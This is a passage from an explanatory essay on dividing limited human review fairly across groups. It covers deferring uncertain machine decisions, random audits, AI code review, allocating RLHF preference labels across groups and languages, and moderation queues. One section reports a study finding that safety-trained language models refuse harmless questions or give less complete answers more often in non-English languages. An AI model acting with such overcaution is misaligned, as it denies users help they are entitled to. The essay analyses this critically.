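Ranking by uncertainty sends them 95 claims from A, containing 35 errors, and five from B, containing one.

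| Rule | Errors left in A | Errors left in B | Total | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 45 | 20 | 65 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% of each group at random | 40.5 | 18 | 58.5 | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| All of group B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Most uncertain claims | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1.1% | 19.0% |

Ranking claims by uncertainty removes more than half of all errors, far more than the other rules do. But it raises the ratio of B's error rate to A's from four to about 17. Random review, which gives every claim an equal chance of review, leaves the ratio at four and corrects only 6.5 errors on average. Reviewing all of B's claims gives priority to the worst-off group and removes all its errors, but leaves 16 more errors in total than ranking by uncertainty does.

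Removing the reviewers would bring the ratio back down without helping anyone, so the levelling-down objection applies here too. A stronger objection to ranking by uncertainty is that the same reviews could have done more for B, which matters if we give priority to the worst-off. By that standard, reviewing all of B is better than ranking by uncertainty if an error in B counts for more than about 1.8 errors in A, as it might if B's claimants are poorer or find it harder to appeal.

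Ranking by uncertainty may not even be the most efficient rule. In B, it found one error in five claims, no better than picking claims at random. In A it found far more, but probably fewer towards the end of the list. If the last ten claims from A contained one error, reviewing ten random claims from B instead should find two on average. The total number of errors left after review would fall from 29 to 28, and B would have 17 instead of 19. The system wastes reviews on A because the same stated uncertainty corresponds to a different chance of error in each group.

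The figures also depend on reviewers correcting every error. If they catch only half of the errors they see, ranking by uncertainty leaves 47 errors and reviewing all of B leaves 55. Deferral itself can affect how well reviewers perform. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports an online experiment in which clinicians sometimes saw an AI system's diagnosis and sometimes learned that it had withheld one.

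That 2025 experiment found that clinicians missed more conditions when the system gave no answer, perhaps because they took that to mean nothing was wrong. The effect appeared among clinicians who were new to AI but not among experienced users, so training might reduce it.

### Does this happen with real classifiers?

The best-known evidence comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, they tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They let each classifier decline the cases it was least sure about, then measured its accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy.

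In one test, the classifier judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it declined half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Its error rate fell in both groups, but went from about 1.5 times as high in the worst group to five times as high. In a test on hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases.

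A classifier that relies on a misleading shortcut can be confident and wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube. Ranking cases by uncertainty puts these patients near the bottom of the radiologist's list, even though they most need review because nobody may have diagnosed or treated them yet.

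Jones and colleagues also explain why declining uncertain cases can make a group's results worse. If a classifier gets most of a group's cases wrong, and its confidence follows a fairly regular bell-shaped pattern, its most confident answers for that group are the most likely to be wrong. Removing the uncertain cases then leaves a higher proportion of errors. If the classifier gets most of the group's cases right, removing the uncertain ones helps.

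The study used datasets on which classifiers were already known to use such shortcuts, so its results show that the problem can occur, but not how often. It also did not test what human reviewers would have done with the cases the classifier declined. Training the classifier to do as well as possible on the group where it performed worst largely solved the problem, and declining cases then helped every group. But this method requires group labels in the training data, which developers may not have.

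*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based deferral disproportionately affects small subgroups, and that researchers often miss this because they compare only broad groups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out every fixed answer for a subgroup, so that no subgroup loses its prediction just for being small.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found much smaller differences in software that predicts whether pupils will answer a question correctly. When the software declined 20% of predictions overall, it declined between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. Age made more difference, with rates of 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. A school that wanted the same review rate in every year group would need a separate cut-off for each.

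However, equal rates of deferral do not guarantee equal results, as random review of the benefit claims showed. Low error rates can also mislead, since a machine can look accurate on a group after declining most of that group's cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) therefore proposes reporting both how many cases the machine answers in each group and how many it gets wrong. It leaves out error rates based on fewer than 25 answers.

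Referring uncertain cases to people can also give a minority too many reviews. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses lenders that have little data on some groups of borrowers. If the machine is often unsure about these applicants, a human decides their cases while others get a fast decision with the machine's help. The applicants sent to a human may wait longer, and their result may depend more on which loan officer they get. The paper argues that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, even though the same uncertainty cut-off applies to everyone.

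They prefer to show the loan officer the machine's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. This is a legal argument based on hypothetical cases, and they say it is unclear whether such warnings improve decisions. The warnings also save no reviewers' time if an officer has to look at every application. But their argument shows why counting reviews is a poor measure of equity, since some reviews help applicants by overturning wrongful refusals and others only delay loans the machine would have approved.

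### Requiring equal error rates

An organisation can deal with group differences directly by adding a constraint. Mozannar and colleagues require the final error rate, after any human decisions, to be the same in every group. This equalises outcomes, and may require dividing reviewers' attention very unequally among the groups.

In the benefits example, suppose A's 20 most uncertain claims contain nine errors. Reviewing those 20 claims, plus 80 chosen at random from B, would leave 36 errors in A and about four in B, or 4% of the claims in each group. That total of about 40 errors is 11 more than ranking by uncertainty would leave, but five fewer than reviewing all of B would leave.

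The fairness constraint has to apply to the final decisions, because a fair classifier and a fair human can still form an unfair system, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) point out in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Suppose each makes errors in 10% of cases in both group A and group B. If they make different mistakes in A but the same mistakes in B, good deferral can avoid nearly all the errors in A and none in B. This could happen if reviewers were more familiar with A's cases, even if they treated everyone the same.

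Charusaie and Samadi also show that finding the best fixed rule under a limit on reviews can be impractically hard, just as it can be hard to choose the most valuable set of objects that will fit in a bag. The problem becomes much easier if some decisions can be made at random, so a lottery among cases near the cut-off can help with computation as well as fairness.

Strict equality between groups can greatly reduce the number of errors reviewers find when errors are much easier to find in one group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this problem for scarce resources in general. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions about established customers and 10,000 about new ones, with 100 errors in each group, and has time for 100 reviews. It has long records on established customers and can pick out their errors exactly. For new customers, it can only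 choose decisions at random, and finds an average of one error per 100 reviews.

| Aim | Reviews of new customers | Errors corrected, established | Errors corrected, new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors corrected | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Same share of errors corrected in each group | 99 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest product of the two groups' corrections | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |

Correcting the same share of errors in each group wastes nearly all the reviewers' time. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this kind of loss has no upper limit. The loss does have a limit under a version of the product rule, the same idea as the Nash welfare used to divide help between groups of mothers. They also suggest counting, for each group, only the errors reviewers could find if they spent all their time on that group. The bank could find 100 errors among established customers or one among new customers,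 so correcting half of each means splitting the reviews evenly, as the product rule does.

Even an equal split corrects only half an error among new customers on average. The bank would help them more by improving its information about them, which the random reviews would begin to do.

### Why some reviews should be random

Reviewers who see only uncertain cases will get a misleading error rate for the machine. In the benefits example, the true error rate is 6.5%, but reviewers would find errors in 36 of the 100 claims they checked. The machine makes errors four times as often in group B as in group A, but reviewers would find errors in 37% of the claims they checked from A and 20% of those from B, so they might conclude that it treats A worse.

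Finding the machine's errors would correct this impression, but they are in claims nobody has checked. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that when an organisation learns the outcomes of only some of its decisions, the gap it observes between groups can differ from the true gap. Retraining the machine on reviewed cases can prolong the problem, because it learns little about the cases in which it was confident but wrong.

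Random checks avoid this, because the cases they select are typical of all the machine's decisions. Suppose the benefits office sets aside ten of every 100 reviews for random checks, five in each group. After ten batches, it has 50 checks per group, and the expected gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. After 50 batches, the gap is more than five standard errors from zero. To estimate the overall error rate, the office has to weight each group by its size, since B makes up half of the checks but only a tenth of the claims.

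Claims can have different chances of being checked. If the office knows each claim's chance, and none is zero, it can count a checked claim that had a 2% chance as 50 claims. A minimum chance for everyone, like the one proposed for calls to mothers, would therefore provide information as well as some protection. But very small chances make the estimate unreliable, because a single unusual claim can change it greatly.

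These checks may barely reduce the number of errors found. If they replace the last ten claims from A on the uncertainty list, which contained one error, they should find about one new error, nearly always in B. If the system's uncertainty were equally reliable in both groups, the checks would find fewer errors than the reviews they replaced, and the office would be missing some errors in exchange for the information.

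Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling can waste that time when the queue is long. Their method gives priority to kinds of case for which the machine has too little data to determine the best decision, and allows only one such case to wait at a time. This is probably a faster way to improve a classifier, but it depends on the developer having divided cases into the right kinds. If the machine treats X-rays with and without chest tubes as one kind, plenty of data on those with tubes could hide its mistakes on those without, whereas a random check could still reveal them.

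A random check is also only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first may accept it too readily, so it is better to hide it during these checks. Sometimes the reviewer can't find out the right answer. Leitão and colleagues note that a shop can discover whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. To learn how many honest customers it turns away, the shop would have to approve a few purchases it would normally decline and accept some fraud as a result.

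### When AI writes the code

Code review shows how quickly a shortage of reviewers can develop. At the software company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

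Because the total tripled, these percentages hide how much work people were still doing.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Some human review | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about four-fifths of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of these may have followed a careful reading. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems reviewers could increase their approvals much more easily than their thorough reviews. A deferral system that counts every approval as a review would overestimate how many errors its reviewers can catch.

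Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a company undoes a change only after someone notices a problem. These measures also miss faults that develop slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain, so they can't show that the 99 pull requests without human review were as sound as the rest.

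Having people fully review a random 5% of those 99 could help to show this. It would add about five full reviews to the existing 65, an increase of 8%. If the reviewers rarely found anything important, the company could leave more code to the AI tools with some confidence. If they found serious faults in one kind of code, the company could send more of that kind to people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human, and keep track of the code that people no longer review. It doesn't say how to choose those changes. The size of a change and the AI reviewer's uncertainty are easy to measure, but the benefit of human review depends on whether a person would find something the AI reviewer missed, and how much damage it would have done. A small change to a payment system may deserve more attention than a large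 change to an internal report.

Equity matters less here than with benefit claims, because a pull request has no claim to anyone's time, though its author might. Developers learn from each other through code review, so a company that assigned human reviewers only to its riskiest changes could leave junior developers with only automated comments on their routine work. The company could guarantee every developer one full human review a month. If there were as many reviewers as developers, this would take up about a third of the commented reviews that a typical reviewer already writes.

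## Whose preferences are collected when a language model is trained

People who compare a language model's answers during training affect every later conversation, including those with users who were never asked for their preferences, whereas people who review benefit claims or code correct a machine one decision at a time. A developer can pay for only a limited number of comparisons, so it has to choose which prompts and languages to cover and whom to ask.

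### From a choice between two answers to a model

Developers use thousands of preference labels, each a choice between two answers, to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. It usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first answer. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the labels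 without a separate reward model.

A coach's attention benefits the smoker who receives it, whereas a labeller's attention benefits users who share the labeller's language or tastes. Equity therefore concerns both whose judgement shapes the model and how well the model serves each group. A developer could ask many Welsh speakers for their opinions and still release a model that writes poor Welsh. It could also serve Welsh speakers well by paying a few professional translators to judge answers in Welsh, without asking many Welsh speakers what they want.

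### Dividing 10,000 labels

Suppose a reward model predicts a group's choices with an error of *b*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels from that group. Here *b* is not a benefit but a measure of how hard the group's preferences are to learn. The square root means that halving the error takes four times as many labels. If group *i* makes up a share *sᵢ* of users and the developer can afford *N* labels, efficiency is the problem:

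minimise Σ *sᵢbᵢ*/√*nᵢ*, subject to Σ *nᵢ* = *N*

One more label from group *i* lowers that group's error by about *bᵢ*/(2*nᵢ*^3/2), and lowers the average error by *sᵢ* times as much. At the best split, an extra label must reduce the average equally wherever it comes from, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving labels from one group to another. So *sᵢbᵢ*/*nᵢ*^3/2 must be the same for every group, which gives:

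*nᵢ* ∝ (*sᵢbᵢ*)^2/3

Take a majority with 90% of users and a minority with 10%, a budget of 10,000 labels, and *b* = 10 for both groups.

| Split | Labels from majority and minority | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 and 1,000 | 10.5% | 31.6% | 12.6% |
| Efficient | 8,120 and 1,880 | 11.1% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| Equal | 5,000 and 5,000 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

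The proportional split gives every user the same chance of being asked, but it is neither efficient nor equal in its results. The minority's error is three times the majority's, and an extra label from the minority would reduce the average error three times as much as one from the majority. Moving 880 labels to the minority lowers its error by 8.5 percentage points and raises the majority's by about half a point. A developer who cares only about the average error should therefore ask more minority users than the proportional split does.

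Efficiency and equity conflict only beyond that point. Moving to an equal split lowers the minority's error by another 8.9 points but raises the majority's by 3.0, and the average error rises to 14.1%. A developer who wanted to minimize the worst-served group's error would choose the equal split. So would a developer who counted an error for one minority user as much as errors for nine majority users.

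Equal numbers of labels produce equal errors only if both groups are equally easy to learn. If *b* were 20 for the minority, perhaps because its members disagree more among themselves, 5,000 labels from each group would leave errors of 14.1% for the majority and 28.3% for the minority. Collecting 8,000 labels from the minority and 2,000 from the majority would make both errors 22.4%, while the most efficient split would give an average error of 14.4%. If *b* is 10 for both groups but a minority label costs twice as much, the most efficient plan includes only about 1,130 minority labels, although it spends more on them than it would if all labels cost the same.

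The formula is a simplification. Below 400 labels it predicts an error above 50%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. It also assumes that a model learns nothing about one group from other groups' labels, though any group's labels can teach a model that an answer should address the question. *Representation Matters* (2021) treats the division of data among groups as part of designing a model. But *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. It proposes using how distinctly a model represents the groups internally to predict which case applies. Before paying for 880 more minority labels, a developer could train the model without some of the minority labels it already has and see whether the minority's error rises.

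### When the majority outvotes the minority

A single score can't fit two groups that want opposite things, however many labels each group supplies. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a single reward model on two groups with different preferences, varying how many users from each group supplied the training labels. GPT-4 simulated the users, so the labels are not real people's opinions.

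| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The model's accuracy for the minority had already collapsed when the minority made up a third of the users. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the model did worse than the 50% or so it would have got by guessing, so too few labels can't fully explain the drop. The model had learned the majority's tastes and applied them to people who often wanted the opposite.

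Training on equal numbers would have lowered overall accuracy only slightly. If ten in every eleven users belonged to the majority, the model trained on that mix would predict 68.9% of all choices correctly, compared with 67.1% for the model trained on equal numbers. That 1.8-point gap could be due to chance, whereas the models' accuracy in predicting the minority's choices differed by 28 points.

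Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group, then training one language model for whichever group is currently worst served. One policy for phoning mothers in India similarly served the worst-off group first. The developer does not need to know in advance who belongs to which group, because the method assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned users and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing, which took four rounds in the tests.

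In a small demonstration with film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the majority had little to lose. It would be harder to satisfy people who want short answers and people who want long ones with the same answer.

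Larger tests used three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. For one pair, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. Ordinary training on ten majority users per minority user won 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used equal numbers from each group, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary training on equal numbers, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three pairs, MaxMin-RLHF led this balanced training by 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the evidence that MaxMin-RLHF improves on ordinary training with balanced data is weak.

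The definition of "worst served" is also a problem, because the group with the lowest score may not be the least satisfied. Adding five to every score in a reward model changes none of its predictions, since only differences between scores matter, so two separately trained reward models can use different scales. A developer would first have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the original model.

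MaxMin-RLHF still needs labels from the minority. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the method serves the minority worse as its share of the data shrinks, probably because a model can't prioritize preferences it has barely learned. A developer who wants to help the worst-served group may therefore need both to weight that group's interests more heavily and to collect more labels from it.

### Asking a wider range of people

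Sorting users into groups helps only if the developer has asked enough kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes an effort to recruit more widely, with ratings from 1,500 online workers in many countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. The researchers deliberately asked about values and controversial topics, on which people often disagree. An anonymous identifier links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

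A sample that matches the census is a proportional split, so it has the weakness the table shows. If all 1,500 participants mirrored a single country, a group with 1% of the population would have about 15 members in the sample, which is enough to include the group but hardly enough to learn what its members want or where they disagree. Matching the census works better when the aim is a fair vote on how a model should behave than when the aim is to serve everyone well, which requires collecting more than a proportional share of the labels from small groups.

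All the participants also spoke English. Recruiting people from many countries in one language brings in a wider range of views, but it leaves out people who can't take part in that language and produces no labels for answers in other languages.

PRISM's profiles matter because most developers can't check which people their models serve. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Efficiency to Equity* that several widely used preference datasets don't record which person gave which label. A developer using them can report average accuracy but can't tell whether the errors fall mostly on the same people.

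### Measuring who is well predicted

Where a dataset does identify its labellers, Gowaikar and colleagues calculate each person's error and apply measures that economists use for income. The best known is the Gini coefficient, half the average difference between two people's errors, divided by the average error:

*G* = Σ |*Eᵤ* − *Eᵥ*| / (2*m*²*Ē*)

The sum runs over all pairs of users *u* and *v*, *m* is the number of users and *Ē* is their average error. A value of 0 means the model predicts everyone equally well. In the example with 10,000 labels, if all users within each group have the same error, the Gini coefficient is 0.15 for the proportional split, 0.09 for the efficient one and 0 for the equal one. Gowaikar and colleagues also use the Kuznets ratio, which compares the fifths of users at the two extremes, and the Atkinson index, which can give more weight to one end of the range.

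These figures depend on whether the calculation uses error rates or accuracy. With accuracy, the Gini coefficient of the proportional split is only 0.02, because accuracies of 89.5% and 68.4% are much closer in relative terms than error rates of 10.5% and 31.6%. The choice of measure can make the same model look fair or unfair, so a developer should say which one it used.

One test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between pairs of AI-generated images. Among people with more than 20 test comparisons, training on preferences raised accuracy from 51.3% to 65.4% and lowered the Gini coefficient of accuracy from 0.11 to 0.08. Efficiency and equality both improved, but accuracy still differed by 92 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted people.

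People gained almost no advantage from contributing labels. The trained model was 65.4% accurate for people whose earlier choices were in its training data and 64.2% accurate for people who were new to it. There was also no clear link between how many labels someone had supplied and how well the model predicted their choices. Whom a developer asks may still matter, because a person can be well served by labels from others with similar tastes. But these results suggest that adding a few more labels from each existing participant would do little for the worst-served ones.

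Equal numbers of labels also produced unequal results in a test on jokes. Gowaikar and colleagues picked 1,000 people with very different senses of humour who had all rated the same 100 jokes, and the Kuznets ratio was still about 4.8. As training continued, average error fell, but the largest individual error grew by a few per cent.

Mehestan scaling, which adjusts each person's scores to make them comparable with everyone else's, cut the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10 and the Kuznets ratio to 2.8, but raised the average squared error from 0.27 to 0.89. Some of that rise may come from the change of scale, since stretching the scores also stretches the errors. If the units before and after scaling are comparable, this is levelling down, because the worst-predicted person's error would have risen from at most 1.03 to at least 2.19, and the Gini coefficient would have improved only because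 everyone else's error grew even faster in relative terms.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) makes the general objection that measures of equality give no particular priority to people who are worse off. A developer who wants to help the worst-served users should report their error as well as the average. Gowaikar and colleagues also define a model's "equality" as the largest error for any user, which suits this purpose better than the Gini coefficient. But one person's error can be very unreliable if they gave only a few labels, so the average error for the worst-served tenth of users may be more useful.

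The way people answer can affect how well a model represents them. In another dataset, 22 people from diverse backgrounds compared photographs of public spaces in Montreal on a scale from −1 to 1. The model tended to be more accurate for people who gave cautious scores near zero. Someone who expresses strong opinions could therefore be poorly represented even if they don't belong to any group a developer would think to check. Giving the model information about each user resulted in 50.2% accuracy, no better than the other methods.

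### Choosing the most useful comparisons

Within each group or language, the developer still has to decide which pairs of answers people should compare. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most efficient. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties, because the reward model learns most from comparisons where it can't predict which answer people will prefer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other, because they provide a clearer training signal.

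Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, then compared ways of choosing which two answers to label. They measured how much training on the labels improved a model's average score on four tests, including tests of maths and truthfulness. They also trained a reward model on the labels and measured how well it did on a separate test.

| How the pair was chosen | Gain on the four tests (points) | Gain for the reward model (points) |
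|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large likely gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer against a small model's, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Labeling 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap improved the language model more than labeling 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset collected without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for the language model, but slightly better for the reward model. The best pairs to label therefore depend on whether the developer will use the labels to train a language model or a reward model.

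The last row shows that a developer can do well on such tests without asking anyone, by assuming that a large model's answer is better than a small one's. This works for skills that larger models are known to have, but it can't reveal what a group of people wants when the larger model doesn't know either. Developers could use these comparisons to teach general skills and reserve human feedback for questions on which people disagree.

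*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave almost no advantage over random choice, while each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. In some training runs, active selection did stop one small model from losing much of its general ability. The researchers tested only one selection method, on models with up to seven billion parameters. By contrast, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports that its method needed fewer labels than the alternatives on film reviews and on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

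The source of the answers may explain some of the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among answers from 30 models of very different quality, whereas Oh and colleagues took all the answers from the model they were training. If those answers are mostly similar, a selection method can find few pairs with large differences in quality. A developer could start with random pairs and use active selection only if a small trial shows a clear gain.

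Both studies used automated judges instead of people, and neither tested whether selection changed how well different groups were served. Selection could change this without anyone noticing. Suppose 55% of the majority prefer answer 1, and 95% of the minority prefer answer 2. With nine majority users for every minority user, half of all users prefer each answer. A method that selects pairs with large gaps would skip this pair, although the minority has a strong preference. A method that selects near-ties would include it, but the developer would learn about the minority's preference only by recording who gave each label.

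### Comparisons can't replace correct answers

Comparing two answers is usually quicker than working out the right one, so a fixed budget can buy more comparisons than correct answers. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to combine the two when the aim is to estimate some quantity, such as how politeness relates to cautious wording. Under their rule, comparisons are worth buying if the ratio of a correct answer's cost to a comparison's cost is higher than the ratio of the information they provide. For example, if a correct answer gives four times as much information as a comparison but costs ten times as much, the developer should buy some comparisons. If it costs only three times as much as a comparison, the rule doesn't guarantee that comparisons are worthwhile.

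The budget has to include some correct answers, however cheap comparisons are. Suppose a request deserves a politeness score of 20 out of 25, and two AI models give it 8 and 10. A person correctly says that 10 is closer, but 10 would be closer for any true score above 9, so more comparisons like this would not show how far off both models are. Dong, Hou and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in their estimate grows without limit as the share of correct answers approaches zero, provided those answers contain information that comparisons lack.

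The method was tested on 5,512 online requests that people had already scored for politeness. For the same budget, it gave more precise estimates than buying only correct answers. The comparisons were derived from the existing scores rather than collected from people, so the test doesn't include the mistakes that hurried labellers would make.

Collecting correct answers from people matters most for groups that the available models misjudge in the same way. If both models mistake one dialect's polite phrases for rudeness, its speakers can only choose the less wrong of two scores. Asking more of them to compare scores would increase their share of the feedback without letting them correct the mistake. A developer could instead ask some of them to score the request themselves or write a better answer.

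### What speakers of other languages lose

Labels are most visibly divided unequally between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 datasets for making language models safer, or 78.5%, were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, also found that English dominates research on safety tests, training methods and attacks, while languages with little digital text get very little attention. These are counts of datasets and studies, not labels, and developers may hold unpublished data, though it would take a lot of it to close a gap this large.

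Efficiency alone would support a more even division. If one language has 50 times as many users as another and both are equally hard to learn, splitting labels in proportion to users gives it 50 times as many, but the efficient split gives it only about 14 times as many. That ratio would be higher if labellers in the smaller language cost more. What a model learns from English labels can also carry over to other languages, which would reduce the need for labels in those languages.

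There is evidence that safety training doesn't carry over equally across languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested four open models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model might refuse or answer vaguely. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of a copy altered so that it no longer refused requests. The share of comparisons the altered copy won measured how much safety training had reduced the model's helpfulness. Because each model is compared with a copy of itself, poor Thai, for example, should weaken both answers.

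Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English. In many of them, it also did less to reduce harmful answers. In Chinese, it reduced harmful answers about as much as in English but still reduced helpfulness more in most of the models. The gap with English was generally larger for languages with less data available.

Refusals explained most of the difference on the questions closest to the line between safe and unsafe. On the other questions, the models rarely refused but gave less practical or less complete answers. A user who asks in Korean may never find out that the answer leaves out a step. A developer who counts only refusals would also miss the drop in quality.

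A small loss of helpfulness can mean that safety training isn't working. The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but its safety training was barely working in them. A developer who tried to equalise only the loss of helpfulness across languages could reproduce this result by weakening protection in languages where it already fails.

Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how many labels each language had contributed, so they can't show that a shortage of labels caused these differences. The Thai results hint that it might have. Thai was the only non-English language in the test that Llama 3.3 officially supports, and on that model it got slightly more protection than English, with a slightly greater loss of helpfulness. But Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, whose developers emphasise support for many languages, protected users fairly evenly across languages and still had larger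 gaps in helpfulness. Training in more languages may not be enough if the labels reward caution but not useful answers.

The measurements also depend on AI, since one model translated the questions and another judged the answers. If the judge is less able to tell good answers from bad in Thai than in English, its choices will be closer to an even split, which raises the measured figure wherever the true one is below half. Yoon and colleagues tried to address this by comparing the judge's choices with people's. Having native speakers write their own questions would be a better test, because they would ask about things that an English list leaves out.

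A developer could measure the value of labels in a neglected language by training two copies of a model on the same budget. The first would use the current mix of labels. For the second, the developer would replace, say, 5% of the English labels with labels from Thai speakers on both harmless and dangerous requests. If the square-root formula is roughly right, English speakers would hardly notice, since losing 5% of their labels would raise the model's error for them by less than 3% of its current value.

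## Human review on online platforms

Social media companies need people to judge a very large number of posts in many languages. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, reports that Meta was trying to remove or restrict about 100 million pieces of content a day on Facebook and Instagram. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, pointed out that even if 99% of these decisions were right, Meta would make a million mistakes a day.

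Software makes most moderation decisions. Meta says that its technology removes most rule-breaking posts before anyone reports them, and that human reviewers check posts whose meaning is unclear or depends on context. The reviewers don't take these posts in the order they arrive.

### Severity, reach and likelihood

Meta ranks posts for review mainly by three factors: how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. It doesn't give their weights, but Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) suggests how the first two fit together. It defines the total impact of prohibited content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. For a post that may or may not break the rules, we can multiply by that chance as well:

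expected harm = chance of a violation × expected views × harm per view

Suppose three posts are waiting.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Expected views | Harm per view | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubious health video | 0.30 | 500,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Fake online shop | 0.80 | 10,000 | 2 | 16,000 |
| Threat to someone in a small group | 0.90 | 40 | 100 | 3,600 |

A reviewer who follows this ranking watches the video first, although it probably breaks no rule, and reads the threat last. The threat's harm per view averages a harm of 4,000 to the person threatened with zero harm to the other 39 readers. Ranking by severity alone, or giving priority to the worst-off, would put the threat first. Meta admitted in 2018 that it couldn't compare such different harms numerically and said it sorted them into categories instead.

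Each factor can cause reviewers to miss harm to some people. Ranking by reach favours posts with large audiences, so people in small groups, or who speak a language with few users, wait longer. Severity depends on which rule a post seems to break, so a hundred mild insults to the same person may count as a hundred minor cases. A classifier estimates the likelihood of a violation, and one that performs poorly on a dialect may give a real threat a low score, much as a model's confident mistakes can keep some patients' X-rays from reaching a radiologist.

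All three factors also concern posts that might do harm if they stay up, so they don't help someone whose harmless post a machine has removed. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that its systems could remove a post without human review when they rated it nearly certain to break the rules. If that rating is wrong, the user needs an appeal or some other check.

Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta says too many of these posts were trivial or clearly allowed, and software may now settle a report without anyone reading it. The change probably makes reviewers more efficient, but a person threatened in a small group may be the only one who knows what the post means, and a report is how they tell the platform. Meta also trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so the software has less chance to improve in languages whose posts rarely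 reach a reviewer.

### A second look for some accounts

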